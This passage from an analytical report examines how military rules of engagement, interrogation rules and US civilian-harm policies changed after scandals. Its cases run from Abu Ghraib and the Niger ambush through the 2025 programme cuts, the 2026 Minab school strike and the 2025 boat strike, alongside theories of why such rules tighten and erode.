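The Canadian rules became tighter and much better defined, but mostly not because of the Inquiry. Work on a common system began after the 1991 Gulf War, and most of it took place in 1993. The chief of the defence staff approved the first version in July 1995, two years before the Inquiry reported. According to a briefing for his successor, Somalia had given the work particular impetus. The numbered rules and the sample soldier's card are still classified, so outsiders can judge the doctrine but not the orders that soldiers carry.

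### Interrogation after Abu Ghraib

In April 2004 the American network CBS broadcast photographs of US soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, near Baghdad. A soldier, Joseph Darby, had given the pictures to Army investigators in January. Rules on interrogation are not rules of engagement, since they do not govern weapons, but they are orders about what soldiers may do to an enemy in their power. The guidance had changed repeatedly:

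- From 1992 an Army manual listed 17 approaches, such as offering incentives or convincing a prisoner that resistance was futile.
- On 2 December 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved harsher techniques for Guantánamo Bay, including stress positions, removal of clothing and the use of dogs to frighten detainees.
- On 15 January 2003 he withdrew that approval, and in April he approved 24 techniques for Guantánamo only.
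- On 14 September 2003 Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, the commander in Iraq, issued a policy that borrowed from the Guantánamo lists and again allowed dogs.
- On 12 October 2003 he replaced it with a narrower one, after his own superiors objected.

The October policy was tighter but still unclear. It dropped dogs from the list of approaches but required any dogs present during an interrogation to wear muzzles, so an interrogator could reasonably have concluded that he was allowed to bring one. Major General George Fay, who investigated the intelligence unit at the prison, found that interrogation policy had changed three times in less than 30 days. He reported confusion about which techniques interrogators could use and who had to approve the unusual ones.

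A separate review panel led by James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, concluded that the photographed abuses were not part of authorised interrogations and that many of the victims were not intelligence targets. Confused guidance is therefore a poor explanation for the sexual humiliation, though it explains the use of dogs well.

#### A law and a list

Congress responded with the Detainee Treatment Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 30 December 2005. It prohibited the Defense Department from using any interrogation technique "not authorized by and listed in" the Army's field manual. This reversed the usual approach for US commanders, who may use any lawful tactic that their rules of engagement do not restrict.

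The U.S. Army published a new list of interrogation approaches in *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* in September 2006. Intellipedia's *Interrogation Operations*, a page from the American intelligence agencies' internal encyclopedia, lists 19 approaches. Three were new since 1992: "Mutt and Jeff", the good-cop, bad-cop routine; "false flag", in which interrogators pretend to come from another country; and separation. Separation, covered in Appendix M of the Army manual, means keeping a detainee apart from other prisoners so that they cannot agree on a story.

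The manual was therefore slightly more permissive than the one it replaced, although much stricter than the policy of September 2003. It specifically prohibited several practices seen in the photographs, including forced nudity, hoods and the use of dogs. An interrogator could have been unsure in October 2003 whether he was allowed to use dogs, and the manual removed that doubt.

The rule on fear is harder to apply. Interrogators may still play on a prisoner's existing fears, but they may not threaten him. Suppose an interrogator truthfully tells a frightened prisoner that the local police want to question him next. Whether this builds on a fear or makes a threat depends on the interrogator's tone and on what the local police are known to do. The manual's test is whether the interrogator would consider it abuse if an enemy did the same to a fellow American soldier. The test is useful, but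 two decent people could answer it differently.

The level of approval required depends on the technique. Ordinary approaches go into an interrogation plan that a supervisor reviews, as they did in 1992. False flag and Mutt and Jeff need a colonel's approval. Separation needs permission from the commander of the whole region, and a general must approve each plan. Soldiers who suspect abuse must report it, and if their own commanders are involved they can go to a lawyer, a chaplain, the military police or an inspector general. These alternatives might have helped Sergeant Franks at Udorn, where the inspector was also the deputy wing commander.

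However, Congress had tied the law to a manual that the Army could rewrite, and the requirement to use that manual did not cover prisoners held by the CIA. Another section of the act did apply to the CIA. It banned "cruel, inhuman, or degrading" treatment, which it defined by reference to constitutional law. In July 2007 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the CIA could meet this standard while slapping prisoners and depriving them of sleep for long periods. Under the same act, a military interrogator could not slap anyone, because slapping was not on the manual's list of permitted techniques, while the CIA had a legal opinion allowing it. The two organisations differed in other ways, but it is hard to see how a lawyer could have read the list as allowing the same treatment.

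### The Niger ambush

On 4 October 2017 Islamic State fighters ambushed an American and Nigerien patrol near the village of Tongo Tongo, killing four soldiers from each country. The deaths drew attention to the mission without a leak. The American unit, a small special forces team called Team Ouallam, had set out the day before to find a local Islamic State leader.

According to the investigation, as reported in *Fallen Soldiers May Receive Valor Awards After Botched Niger Mission* (2018), two captains who had agreed on a "capture or kill" mission described it as something safer, submitting a plan copied from an earlier low-risk reconnaissance patrol. The War Zone's *The U.S. Military's Niger Ambush Investigation Raises More Questions Than It Answers* describes the team leader pasting details of the new mission into an existing template.

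The wording mattered because it determined who would see the plan. U.S. Africa Command's *Executive Summary (EXSUM) of Army Regulation (AR) 15-6 Investigation Findings* gives a chain of command running from the captain leading the team to a major in Niamey, Niger's capital, then a colonel in Germany and two generals. Another captain was standing in for the major that week. *Multiple failures led to ambush of American soldiers in Niger* (Martinez, 2018) reports that this stand-in approved the plan in the "incorrect belief" that he had the authority. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an accurate description would have gone to a higher level and probably brought more support, including aircraft and armoured vehicles.

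After the team had left its base, superiors ordered it to join another unit's raid. When bad weather stopped that raid, they sent the team to search an abandoned enemy camp. The team had therefore been following orders from above for hours by the time of the ambush, so the copied plan alone does not explain the soldiers' deaths. *Niger Report Highlights Bravery of U.S. Troops, Notes Training, Planning Deficiencies* (Garamone, 2018) gives the official conclusion that no single factor within American control caused the deaths.

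The captains may not have meant to deceive anyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon probe into deadly Niger attack finds mistakes, but recommends no punishment* (2018), published two days before the military's summary, cites unnamed officials who said the report advised against discipline because the officers had believed they could approve the mission themselves. The summary left the question of discipline open. Air Force Times' *Niger investigation* (2018) reports that the investigation made no recommendation on punishment and referred the matter to Special Operations Command. SOF News' *Niger Ambush Investigation Briefed to Press on May 10, 2018* makes the officers' belief more plausible, since it reports that investigators found the approval process "contradictory and ambiguous".

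After a classified briefing, Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia told Gould (2018) that he thought the military was hiding its activities in Niger. He asked whether the legal authority to train and equip local forces had become "a fig leaf" for combat missions.

#### Prudence without a definition

By May 2018 the main change was that capture-or-kill missions had stopped. General Thomas Waldhauser, the head of Africa Command, said none of its units had received approval for one since the ambush. In PBS's *Pentagon to release final report on Niger ambush*, he described his forces as "far more prudent". Teams could now take heavily armoured vehicles and more powerful weapons, which probably improved their safety more than new paperwork would have.

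None of this settled what counts as a capture-or-kill mission. A patrol leader who visits a village to meet its elders, and hopes to find a wanted man there, could honestly call the mission a meeting, a reconnaissance or an attempted capture. His choice determines who has to approve it. The summary did recommend better planning and approval procedures, and Defense Secretary James Mattis gave senior leaders four months to complete a review. SOF News predicted that the process would become more restrictive, but it was not reporting a new rule.

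If the eventual rules only raised the approval level, they could make the original problem worse. A team that needs a general's approval for a capture mission, but only a major's for a reconnaissance, has a reason to write "reconnaissance" in its plan. The higher the approval level, the more time and trouble an inaccurate description can save. A better-defined rule would specify which facts make a patrol a capture mission, such as having a named target, and require the plan to state them.

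### The cases compared

The table applies the four points to these cases, to the Lavelle affair and to the two main laws associated with Cambodia. Disclosure of the secret raids at most helped the War Powers Resolution pass, and it did not cause the bombing ban.

| Case and new text | Is the action named? | Who must approve? | Is a borderline case settled? | What must be reported? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
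| Lavelle: Moorer's message, 1972 | Same words as before | No change | No, linked radars remain in dispute | No change, though a later Air Force message bans false reports | Restated |
| Cambodia: bombing ban, 1973 | Yes, combat in named countries is banned | Only Congress can allow more | Mostly | Nothing new | Tighter and better defined |
| Cambodia: War Powers Resolution, 1973 | No, "hostilities" has no definition | Congress, after 60 days | No | Written report within 48 hours | Tighter, clearer on reporting |
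| Somalia: manual of 2001 | Yes, with property separate from self-defence | Higher for soldiers' cards | Fleeing thief yes, armed intruder partly | Fixed list after any shooting | Tighter and better defined |
| Abu Ghraib: act of 2005 and manual of 2006 | Yes, 19 approaches | Colonel or general for three of them | Dogs yes, threats partly | Suspected abuse, with routes around the commander | Tighter than in 2003 and better defined |
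| Niger: practice by May 2018 | No | No missions approved | No | Review under way | Tighter |

Nearly every change made the rules tighter, and half also made them better defined. Detailed accounts of what had confused soldiers were available for the Canadian manual and the interrogation manual, and each took more than two years to write. Moorer's message and the halt in Africa were quick responses by commanders who needed the risk to stop. Time alone was not enough. The War Powers Resolution also took years, and although it states exactly what reports a president owes, it does not precisely define the hostilities that require them.

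### Is there a good case for vague rules?

McMillan has a serious reason for leaving out examples. If a card shows soldiers five situations in which they may shoot, some will assume they may not shoot in a sixth, even to save their lives. Others will treat the examples as a complete list of what is forbidden. A drafter in Ottawa also knows less about a particular night in Belet Huen than the sentry on duty does.

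Drafters can include examples without making them exhaustive. The 2001 manual introduces its examples of hostile intent with the word "may", and the right of self-defence applies whether or not a situation appears among them. Major Pommet, one of Mathieu's company commanders, went further and gave his soldiers situations to practise on, which he had to invent because the rules contained none. He did this without instructions, and his work reportedly impressed a military board that visited in the spring of 1993.

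A vague rule can also leave the judgement to a commander rather than to the person on the spot. In Somalia, Mathieu used the gap in the rules to tell everyone to shoot thieves. Soldiers who doubted that this was legal had to decide whether to disobey him, whereas with a clearer rule they could have pointed him to the text.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules take more work to write than open-ended standards but less to apply, because the answers are worked out in advance rather than case by case. Precision is therefore worth the effort when the same situation comes up often. Thieves came through the wire at Belet Huen week after week, so a few days spent defining the response would soon have been worthwhile. Capture-or-kill missions in Niger were presumably much rarer, so it may have been sensible to let a senior officer judge each one. Even then, the captains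 needed a precise rule for recognising which missions he had to review.

Precise rules can also go out of date, as the words "activated against" did once the North Vietnamese linked their radars. The remedy is a quick way to amend the text. Canada had no procedure for this in 1992, and the Somalia Inquiry recommended creating one, with new training after each change. Under the 2001 manual, the chief of the defence staff can approve a request within hours, although complex ones may take weeks.

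#### Keeping the enemy guessing

Officers also defend vague rules by arguing that an enemy who knows exactly where the limit is can operate just inside it, which is a real danger. The Canadian manual warns that a leak of the rules could jeopardise a commander's options, and it describes many agitators as experts in "troop-baiting", meaning provoking soldiers until they overreact. A crowd that knew soldiers were not allowed to respond to thrown stones might throw more.

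This is an argument for secrecy, but a secret rule can still be precise. Canada published the principles and classified the numbered rules. Vague wording protects a rule much less well, because an enemy can learn a good deal by watching what soldiers do. It also leaves a force's own soldiers unsure what they are allowed to do.

A card that hundreds of soldiers carry is harder to keep secret, so some risk remains that an enemy will learn the rules. But this can sometimes help. If local people know that soldiers will fire at anyone who keeps approaching a checkpoint after two warnings, most of them will stop. The Canadian manual allows headquarters, when it would be an advantage, to release a general description of the force soldiers may use.

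The interrogation manual is the hardest test of the argument, because a detainee who has studied its list of techniques could prepare for them. In 2006 officials debated whether to classify the section on techniques, but the U.S. Army approved the whole manual for public release with no limit on distribution. Publication may have made techniques such as Mutt and Jeff, the good cop, bad cop routine, less effective. But it also gave the Army a list that soldiers, lawyers, legislators and prisoners could check, which mattered a good deal because the Army's secret and shifting guidance had just ended in scandal.

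Open-ended rules are easiest to justify for rare, unpredictable situations, provided everyone knows who makes the decision. They are hard to justify for situations soldiers meet every week. The need to keep an enemy guessing is mostly a reason to classify the rules rather than leave them open-ended.

### The cases nobody hears about

Vague rules appear in most of these scandals, but that does not prove they cause scandals, because vague rules may simply be common. If a hypothetical country had 1,000 deployments, 800 under vague rules and 200 under precise ones, and 1 per cent of each group ended in scandal, vague rules would be present in eight of the ten scandals even though they made no difference. To measure their effect, a researcher would also need to know about the deployments where nothing went wrong, which inquiries rarely study.

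Differences in exposure can even reverse the result. Suppose that soldiers broke the rules in 24 of 800 deployments with vague rules (3 per cent) and 2 of 200 with precise ones (1 per cent). If outsiders learned of both violations under precise rules but only 6 of the 24 under vague rules, because it was harder to tell that anyone had done wrong, the apparent rates would be 1 per cent for precise rules and 0.75 per cent for vague ones. The vague rules would look slightly safer, although their true violation rate was three times as high.

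The Niger mission became known because soldiers died. If other teams had copied old plans in the same way and come home safely, few people would have had a reason to check their paperwork. The ambush therefore cannot show whether the two captains were unusual or were following common practice. Similarly, soldiers in the Canadian battle group had fired at other fleeing Somalis in January and February 1993 without punishment, and those shootings received attention only after the killings in March.

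Witnesses in a scandal also have a stake in how the rules are described, because a soldier facing a court martial benefits if they were confusing, while the officers responsible for them benefit if they were clear. Colonel Serge Labbé, the Canadian commander in Somalia, insisted that the rules were precise enough and told Ottawa that soldiers had practised applying them "hundreds of times". The Inquiry found overwhelming evidence that there had been no such training. The conflicting cards support the soldiers' account in this case, but other cases may have no documents to settle the matter.

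Secrecy also distorts the evidence about new rules, because outsiders can see tightening more easily than better definition. A commander can announce a halt in one sentence, but the text that defines a mission more exactly is often classified. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *U.S. notes failures, acts of bravery in Niger attack* reports that after the Niger ambush, the Pentagon released eight pages and withheld a report of about 180. A redacted version of the longer findings, U.S. Africa Command's *Army Regulation (AR) 15-6 Investigation Findings*, became available as a court exhibit in March 2020. Some rules that look merely tighter may therefore also be better defined in ways that only the people under them know.

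## What do stricter rules achieve, and how long do they last?

Casualty counts sometimes show the effects of a new rule even when the rule itself is secret. The best data of this kind come from American efforts to reduce harm to civilians between 2008 and 2026. Commanders had authority for most of the strikes that prompted these efforts, and usually acted on bad information rather than against orders. The case shows what happens to rules after public exposure, but it is a poor guide to how armed forces punish people who exceed their authority.

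### The Afghan directives

On 22 August 2008 American aircraft bombed Azizabad, a village in western Afghanistan. The US military at first acknowledged five to seven civilian deaths, while the United Nations counted 90. After mobile-phone footage of the dead appeared, a second investigation raised the American figure to 33. General David McKiernan, who commanded the NATO force, issued a directive in September telling troops to use force more sparingly.

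The following May, aircraft bombed Granai, another western village, killing at least 26 civilians by the American count and 140 by the Afghan government's. Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, found that some of the strikes had not followed its guidance, so they are a partial exception to the pattern of authorised strikes.

McKiernan's successor, General Stanley McChrystal, issued a stricter tactical directive in July 2009. It told leaders to limit air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. Troops could bomb a house only under certain conditions, which the command removed from the public version. They could still defend themselves if they had no other option. McChrystal accepted that restraint put his troops at risk, but argued that turning the population against them would be more dangerous.

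The UN mission in Afghanistan counted civilian deaths throughout this period.

| Year | All civilian deaths | Caused by Afghan government and foreign forces | Of these, from air strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2,118 | 828 | 552 |
| 2009 | 2,412 | 596 | 359 |
| 2010 | 2,777 | 440 | 171 |

Civilian deaths from air strikes fell by 69 per cent between 2008 and 2010. Aircraft released roughly 5,000 weapons in both years, so a drop in bombing cannot explain the fall. The number of US troops roughly tripled over the same period, which would ordinarily have meant more fighting and more accidents. Total civilian deaths still rose, because insurgents killed many more people.

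These figures are good evidence that the command's efforts worked, but they cannot isolate the effect of McChrystal's directive, because McKiernan had already tightened the rules, and surveillance and training were changing too. The directive also took effect halfway through 2009, so that year's count covers both the old rules and the new.

### Did restraint endanger the troops?

Many soldiers thought so. In September 2009 insurgents ambushed American trainers and Afghan troops at Ganjgal, in eastern Afghanistan, and a command post refused their repeated requests for artillery. Four Americans died in the fight and a fifth died later of his wounds. Army investigators blamed leaders at the command post. McChrystal's directive allowed supporting fire in self-defence, so the officers who refused the requests may have applied it more strictly than he intended.

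General David Petraeus dealt with this problem when he revised the directive in August 2010. He kept the emphasis on protecting civilians and required the commander approving a strike to determine first that no civilians were present, with two exceptions related to troop safety. But he barred subordinate commanders from adding restrictions without his approval. Without this rule, several levels of command could each have added a margin of safety.

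American deaths in Afghanistan rose from about 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010, but the number of troops grew in about the same proportion, so the death rate hardly changed. Roadside bombs caused more than half of the coalition's combat deaths in 2010, and permission to bomb houses would have directly prevented few of those. Critics could still take the higher death toll as proof that restraint was killing soldiers.

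Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research centre CNA, studied civilian casualties for the US military using incident records and interviews with commanders. He published the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010) with Sarah Sewall, followed by *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013). Lewis found that the force had reduced civilian casualties without an apparent increase in its own casualties or loss of effectiveness. He also found that about half of the incidents began with troops mistaking civilians for fighters. Rules on acceptable civilian losses do little to prevent such mistakes, because the person approving the strike believes no civilians are present.

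Lewis had no similar force without the directive for comparison, so he compared the same force at different times. Much of his evidence was classified, so outsiders cannot easily check it. His finding is a reason to doubt that restraint caused many soldiers' deaths overall, but it cannot rule out that some soldiers died because of it.

*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), by Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro, examined what happened after foreign forces harmed civilians. It compared Afghan districts with similar past trends in violence and found that a typical incident of civilian harm led to about six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. It found no similar effect in Iraq, although Condra and Shapiro did find one in 2012 with finer data.

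The study did not test the directive itself. In districts where troops harm civilians, fighting may be about to get worse for some other reason, and matching on past violence cannot fully rule this out. Felter and Shapiro still make a plausible case in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (2017) that restraint has military value, because civilians decide whether to give information to the troops or to the insurgents.

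If they are right, restraint can save soldiers' lives overall and still look foolish to the soldiers practising it. A patrol that cannot call in an air strike faces the added risk that afternoon. The attacks prevented by its restraint might have come weeks later, possibly against a different unit, and nobody can count attacks that never happened.

The improvement did not last for the whole war. In 2017 the Trump administration loosened the rules for air strikes in Afghanistan, including the requirement that targets be close to friendly forces. Neta Crawford, of the Costs of War research project, calculated that civilian deaths from US-led air strikes rose by about 330 per cent between 2016 and 2019. Bombing also became more frequent, so the looser rules explain only part of the increase.

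### Kabul, Baghuz and the 2022 plan

On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called it a "righteous strike". The *New York Times* then showed that the supposed bomber worked for an aid group, and the Pentagon admitted its mistake on 17 September. The Air Force's inspector general found no breach of the law, and nobody was punished.

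In November the newspaper disclosed that a 2019 American strike at Baghuz, in Syria, had hit a crowd that included women and children. A special operations unit had classed the strike as self-defence, which let it bypass much of the usual review. One Air Force officer estimated that the unit made this claim for about 80 per cent of its strikes. A later Army review found no violation of the rules of engagement but criticised the military's reporting of the strike. Like protective reaction over North Vietnam, self-defence was a permitted category broad enough to cover many strikes.

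The following month the reporter Azmat Khan published the military's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The assessments contained many errors and no finding of wrongdoing. The monitoring group Airwars estimated that the campaign against Islamic State killed more than 8,000 civilians from 2014 to 2018, while the official figure was roughly 1,500, according to an Atlantic article that RecentlyHeard reposted.

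Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, ordered a reform plan in January 2022 and released it that August. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, which the department was to complete by the end of September 2025, according to the Defense Department's internal watchdog (DoD Inspector General, 2026). It drew on nine earlier studies, so lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. On 21 December 2023, the department issued an instruction that assigned responsibilities and set procedures for preventing, investigating and responding to civilian harm.

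Congress had required a policy of this kind in the defence act for fiscal year 2019, before the Kabul strike. Officials began drafting the instruction in January 2020 and took almost four years to issue it. The reform therefore began before the 2021 disclosures, though they probably led to more money and urgency for it. Congress also passed a law requiring a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office for training, data and research.

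On the four-point test, the programme changed reporting more than it changed what commanders were allowed to do. It placed advisers with the regional commands to map where civilians lived, suggest less risky ways to attack, and investigate reports afterwards. The advisers could not veto a strike, so commanders kept the same authority but had better information.

The programme developed slowly. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified staff, and the steering committee did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024. By February 2025, officials had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed four. A database for tracking civilian harm was due to open that October.

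### The cuts of 2025

In February 2025 the acting head of the Pentagon's policy office and the secretary of the Army each proposed major changes to the programme. Ismay and Khan report in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that employees learned soon afterwards that the policy office for civilian harm and the new centre would close.

Hegseth, newly in office, had asked senior commanders for their views on three options for the civilian-protection programme: cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish it (ProPublica, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, Defense One, 2026). Nine commanders chose the first, which preserved the most. The two responsible for nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three and asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned that cuts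 would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".

The cuts went much deeper than most of the commanders had accepted. Defense One reports that staff fell from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time, a cut of close to 90 per cent. Central Command wanted to keep 16 staff, said it needed at least nine, and ended up with one.

Hegseth never announced a decision, and the inspector general was still waiting for one in April 2026. By then the department had stopped funding the database, the steering committee no longer met, and many staff had left or moved to other jobs. One command had largely stopped the work by March 2025, and another did not want to spend money on a programme that might change. This uncertainty led the department to dismantle much of the system, although the instruction formally remained in force.

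Other rules loosened at the same time. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) drew on more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, who said that lethal force could be approved at a lower level and used against broader categories of target. An air campaign in Yemen that spring killed 153 civilians and wounded 243, by the Pentagon's count. Two strikes caused most of the deaths. The campaign overlapped with the cuts, so its death toll is not a measure of how many of those people a full staff would have saved.

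### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iran puts the death toll at 168. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of how it happened, based on what officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry said.

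The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 a wall separated it from the compound, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database, and the site remained listed as a military facility.

Planners put it into Maven, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and managing targets, along with the other candidates for the opening attack. Work on target lists that had once taken hours now took minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date information, but Palantir says it is not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

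No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory, so planners broke no rule by skipping one. The target went through the approval process, and the strike was authorised as this report uses the term.

It is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school. Allam's sources thought the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year, but the officials who spoke to Bloomberg could not say whether a check would have raised doubts about this site. Each member of a team of 16 would have had to examine more than 60 targets for the first day alone. But such a team was meant to compare recent images with old labels, and the evidence was visible by satellite. The cuts probably made the mistake more likely, though the separate databases and the rush to finish the list would have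 been dangerous even with a full staff.

#### What officials have found

Hegseth announced a formal investigation on 13 March. According to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, a general from outside Central Command was to lead it, and Hegseth promised to share the truth "when we have it". Bloomberg's sources said in September the report had been nearly complete for several months.

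Bloomberg later reported in The Straits Times (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*) that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the Pentagon's report on the school strike until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. On 22 November 2026, the Russian regional site 72news.ru, relaying The Atlantic, still listed the cause of the strike as undisclosed (*Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*). The public therefore knows about the American findings almost entirely from leaks.

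UN investigators reported in September that they had reasonable grounds to believe the attacks on Minab and on Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people, were war crimes. They concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target in Minab, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Their report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes.

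The inspector general's published report of 13 May 2026 is an official finding about the programme rather than the school. It found that officials had not fully completed any of the 11 objectives and that the department might be failing to comply with its own policy, which federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief would not agree that he needed a plan to ensure compliance. A former head of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" because it played down how thoroughly officials had gutted the work. Just Security goes further than the inspector general and argues that the Pentagon is violating the law.

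#### The plan to restore the staff

Elbridge Colby, the policy chief, had already proposed a partial reversal in April. In a memo to Hegseth, he asked for 70 full-time posts, about 35 per cent of the original number. The plan would let every regional command rebuild a small team and would move the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. The commanders Hegseth had polled the year before endorsed it.

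At the end of July The Atlantic reported that a plan to restore up to half of the posts Hegseth had cut was awaiting his signature. That does not quite match an increase from about 24 people to 70, which would restore only around a quarter of the lost posts. Restoring half would mean a staff of roughly 110. The Atlantic may have been describing a later or more generous version of the plan.

On 31 August, WJCT's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still exploring the restoration. By late November, there was no public sign that Hegseth had approved it.

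### Practical drift

Scott Snook, a former Army officer who studies organisations, developed one explanation of why rules weaken. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines how two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. He calls the underlying process "practical drift", and it works as follows:

1. Officials write strict rules for a whole organisation, often after a failure and with the worst case in mind.
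2. On ordinary days the rules are a nuisance, so each unit finds shortcuts that suit its own work. Nothing goes wrong, and the shortcuts become normal.
3. Each unit still assumes that the others are following the written rules.
4. An unusual situation makes the units depend on one another, and their different habits collide.

In northern Iraq, fighter pilots were supposed to check the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered, but helicopter crews had become used to going in first. The crews also kept using an identification code meant for outside the zone. The fighter pilots expected no friendly aircraft and got the wrong response to their electronic query. After such an accident, officials usually write stricter rules, and people can start to depart from those too.

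The self-defence strikes in Syria fit this pattern well, since a category meant for emergencies gradually came into everyday use. Part of the Minab story fits too, because the analyst, the planners and the staff who relied on Maven could each believe that someone else was checking.

Working practice can also become stricter than the rules. The refusal of artillery at Ganjgal may be one example, and the routine but voluntary civilian-harm reviews are another. The reviews were useful, but they depended on habit and spare staff, so planners could drop them without changing any written rule.

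### Goldsmith's cycles

The cuts themselves began at the top, so drift does not explain them. Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004, offers a more political explanation in *The Terror Presidency* (2007), where he describes cycles of caution and aggression in the intelligence agencies. After an attack, politicians demand boldness and officials take more risks. When the public learns what the officials did, politicians investigate, and officials become cautious to protect themselves. The next attack brings complaints that they were too timid.

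American rules on civilian harm have swung in a similar way. Scandals in 2008 and 2009 led to restraint, the rules loosened in 2017, and the disclosures of 2021 led to a new programme. The 2025 cuts came before the Minab strike and talk of restoring the staff. The swings were a few years apart on average. Hegseth told assembled generals there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement", the complaint about timidity that Goldsmith's theory would predict.

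The cuts of 2025 followed an election and the arrival of a defense secretary who had long opposed such limits, not a new attack on the United States. Fear of punishment also explains little, because nobody had been punished over Kabul. The commanders mostly wanted to keep the restraint, although the theory implies that they would welcome more freedom. They had come to see restraint as useful in their work, as Lewis had argued it was, and as Felter and Shapiro had too.

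The two explanations imply different remedies. Inspections and regular training can catch drift, because senior leaders still want the rule. They are much weaker against a defense secretary who does not want it, since he controls the inspectors' budgets and the trainers' jobs. To outlast him, a rule needs support from outside his control, usually a statute.

### Which parts survived?

| Part | Condition by autumn 2026 |
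|---|---|
| Statute | Still in force, requiring a policy, a senior official in charge of it and a centre |
| Department instruction | Still in force, but under review |
| Annual casualty report | Still published |
| Staff | Cut by about 90 per cent |
| Database | No funding |
| Training and lessons | The centre had lost its leadership and many of its staff |

The rules that Congress had put into law lasted longest. President Obama had required public reports on casualties from counterterrorism strikes by executive order, and President Trump cancelled that requirement in 2019. By then Congress had passed a law requiring an annual report from the Pentagon. The report for 2025 still appeared, and it was the source of the official toll for Yemen.

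The centre's survival in law did not mean much on its own. The law requires the defense secretary to operate a centre, but the inspector general's summary of the law includes no minimum number of staff. A secretary can therefore keep an almost empty office and claim to comply. Congress could have been more specific, as it was in 1991 when it required written findings for covert action.

The statute did give opponents of the cuts a legal argument. In May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal one of the legal requirements, which suggests its officials found the law inconvenient. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* quotes Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, telling Army leaders that they were "in violation of the law right now". In a letter reported by ProPublica, ten Democratic lawmakers later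 made a similar argument, citing the inspector general's description of the work as largely "inactive".

Some experience also survived among the officers. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote to his troops that the law of armed conflict was a source of their legitimacy rather than a constraint on them. In October 2026 his command held a symposium on avoiding civilian harm. This experience matters for rebuilding the programme, but a symposium does not replace someone checking a target. Software may take over some of that checking. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes an AI assistant that the Pentagon developed to speed up the remaining work. Palantir has also added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

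Colby's case for restoring staff shows how much legal duties shaped what officials were willing to save. He argued that 70 people could handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to people the military had harmed, all of which happen after a strike. No law required the pre-strike review that might have spared the school.

Congress may now change the law again. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the Minab report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of finishing it, and the Senate's draft is also meant to force its release. As of 17 November, negotiators had not agreed on a final bill, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January. Neither provision that The Straits Times describes would require a civilian-harm review before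 a strike.

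## Does exposure strengthen civilian control?

Exposure can strengthen one group of civilians without helping another. For example, Hegseth and the members of Congress who want the Minab report from him are all civilians. The group that benefits may gain information, the power to approve operations or the power to punish.

In earlier cases, exposure gave different powers to different civilians. Senators could punish Lavelle but gained no say over targets, while the new rules on Army surveillance and covert action gave the defense secretary and the president powers of approval. The US strikes on alleged drug boats are a harder test of whether exposure strengthens civilian control, because the defense secretary had authorised the attack that caused the scandal.

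### The strike of 2 September 2025

On 2 September 2025, US forces fired on a boat in the Caribbean with 11 people on board, whom they accused of carrying drugs. Two people survived the first strike, and a second strike killed them. The attack began a campaign, later named Operation Southern Spear, that had killed 249 people by 30 November 2026, according to Truthout's *Trump Admin Kills 6 in Boat Strike*.

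On 28 November The Washington Post (2025) reported, citing two people with direct knowledge of the operation, that Hegseth had given a spoken order. One of the two said, "The order was to kill everybody." On 1 December the White House confirmed that there had been two strikes but denied that Hegseth had given such an order. Its spokeswoman said Admiral Frank Bradley had ordered the second strike (Bloomberg Government, *White House Backs Hegseth and Confirms Second Boat Strike*, 2025).

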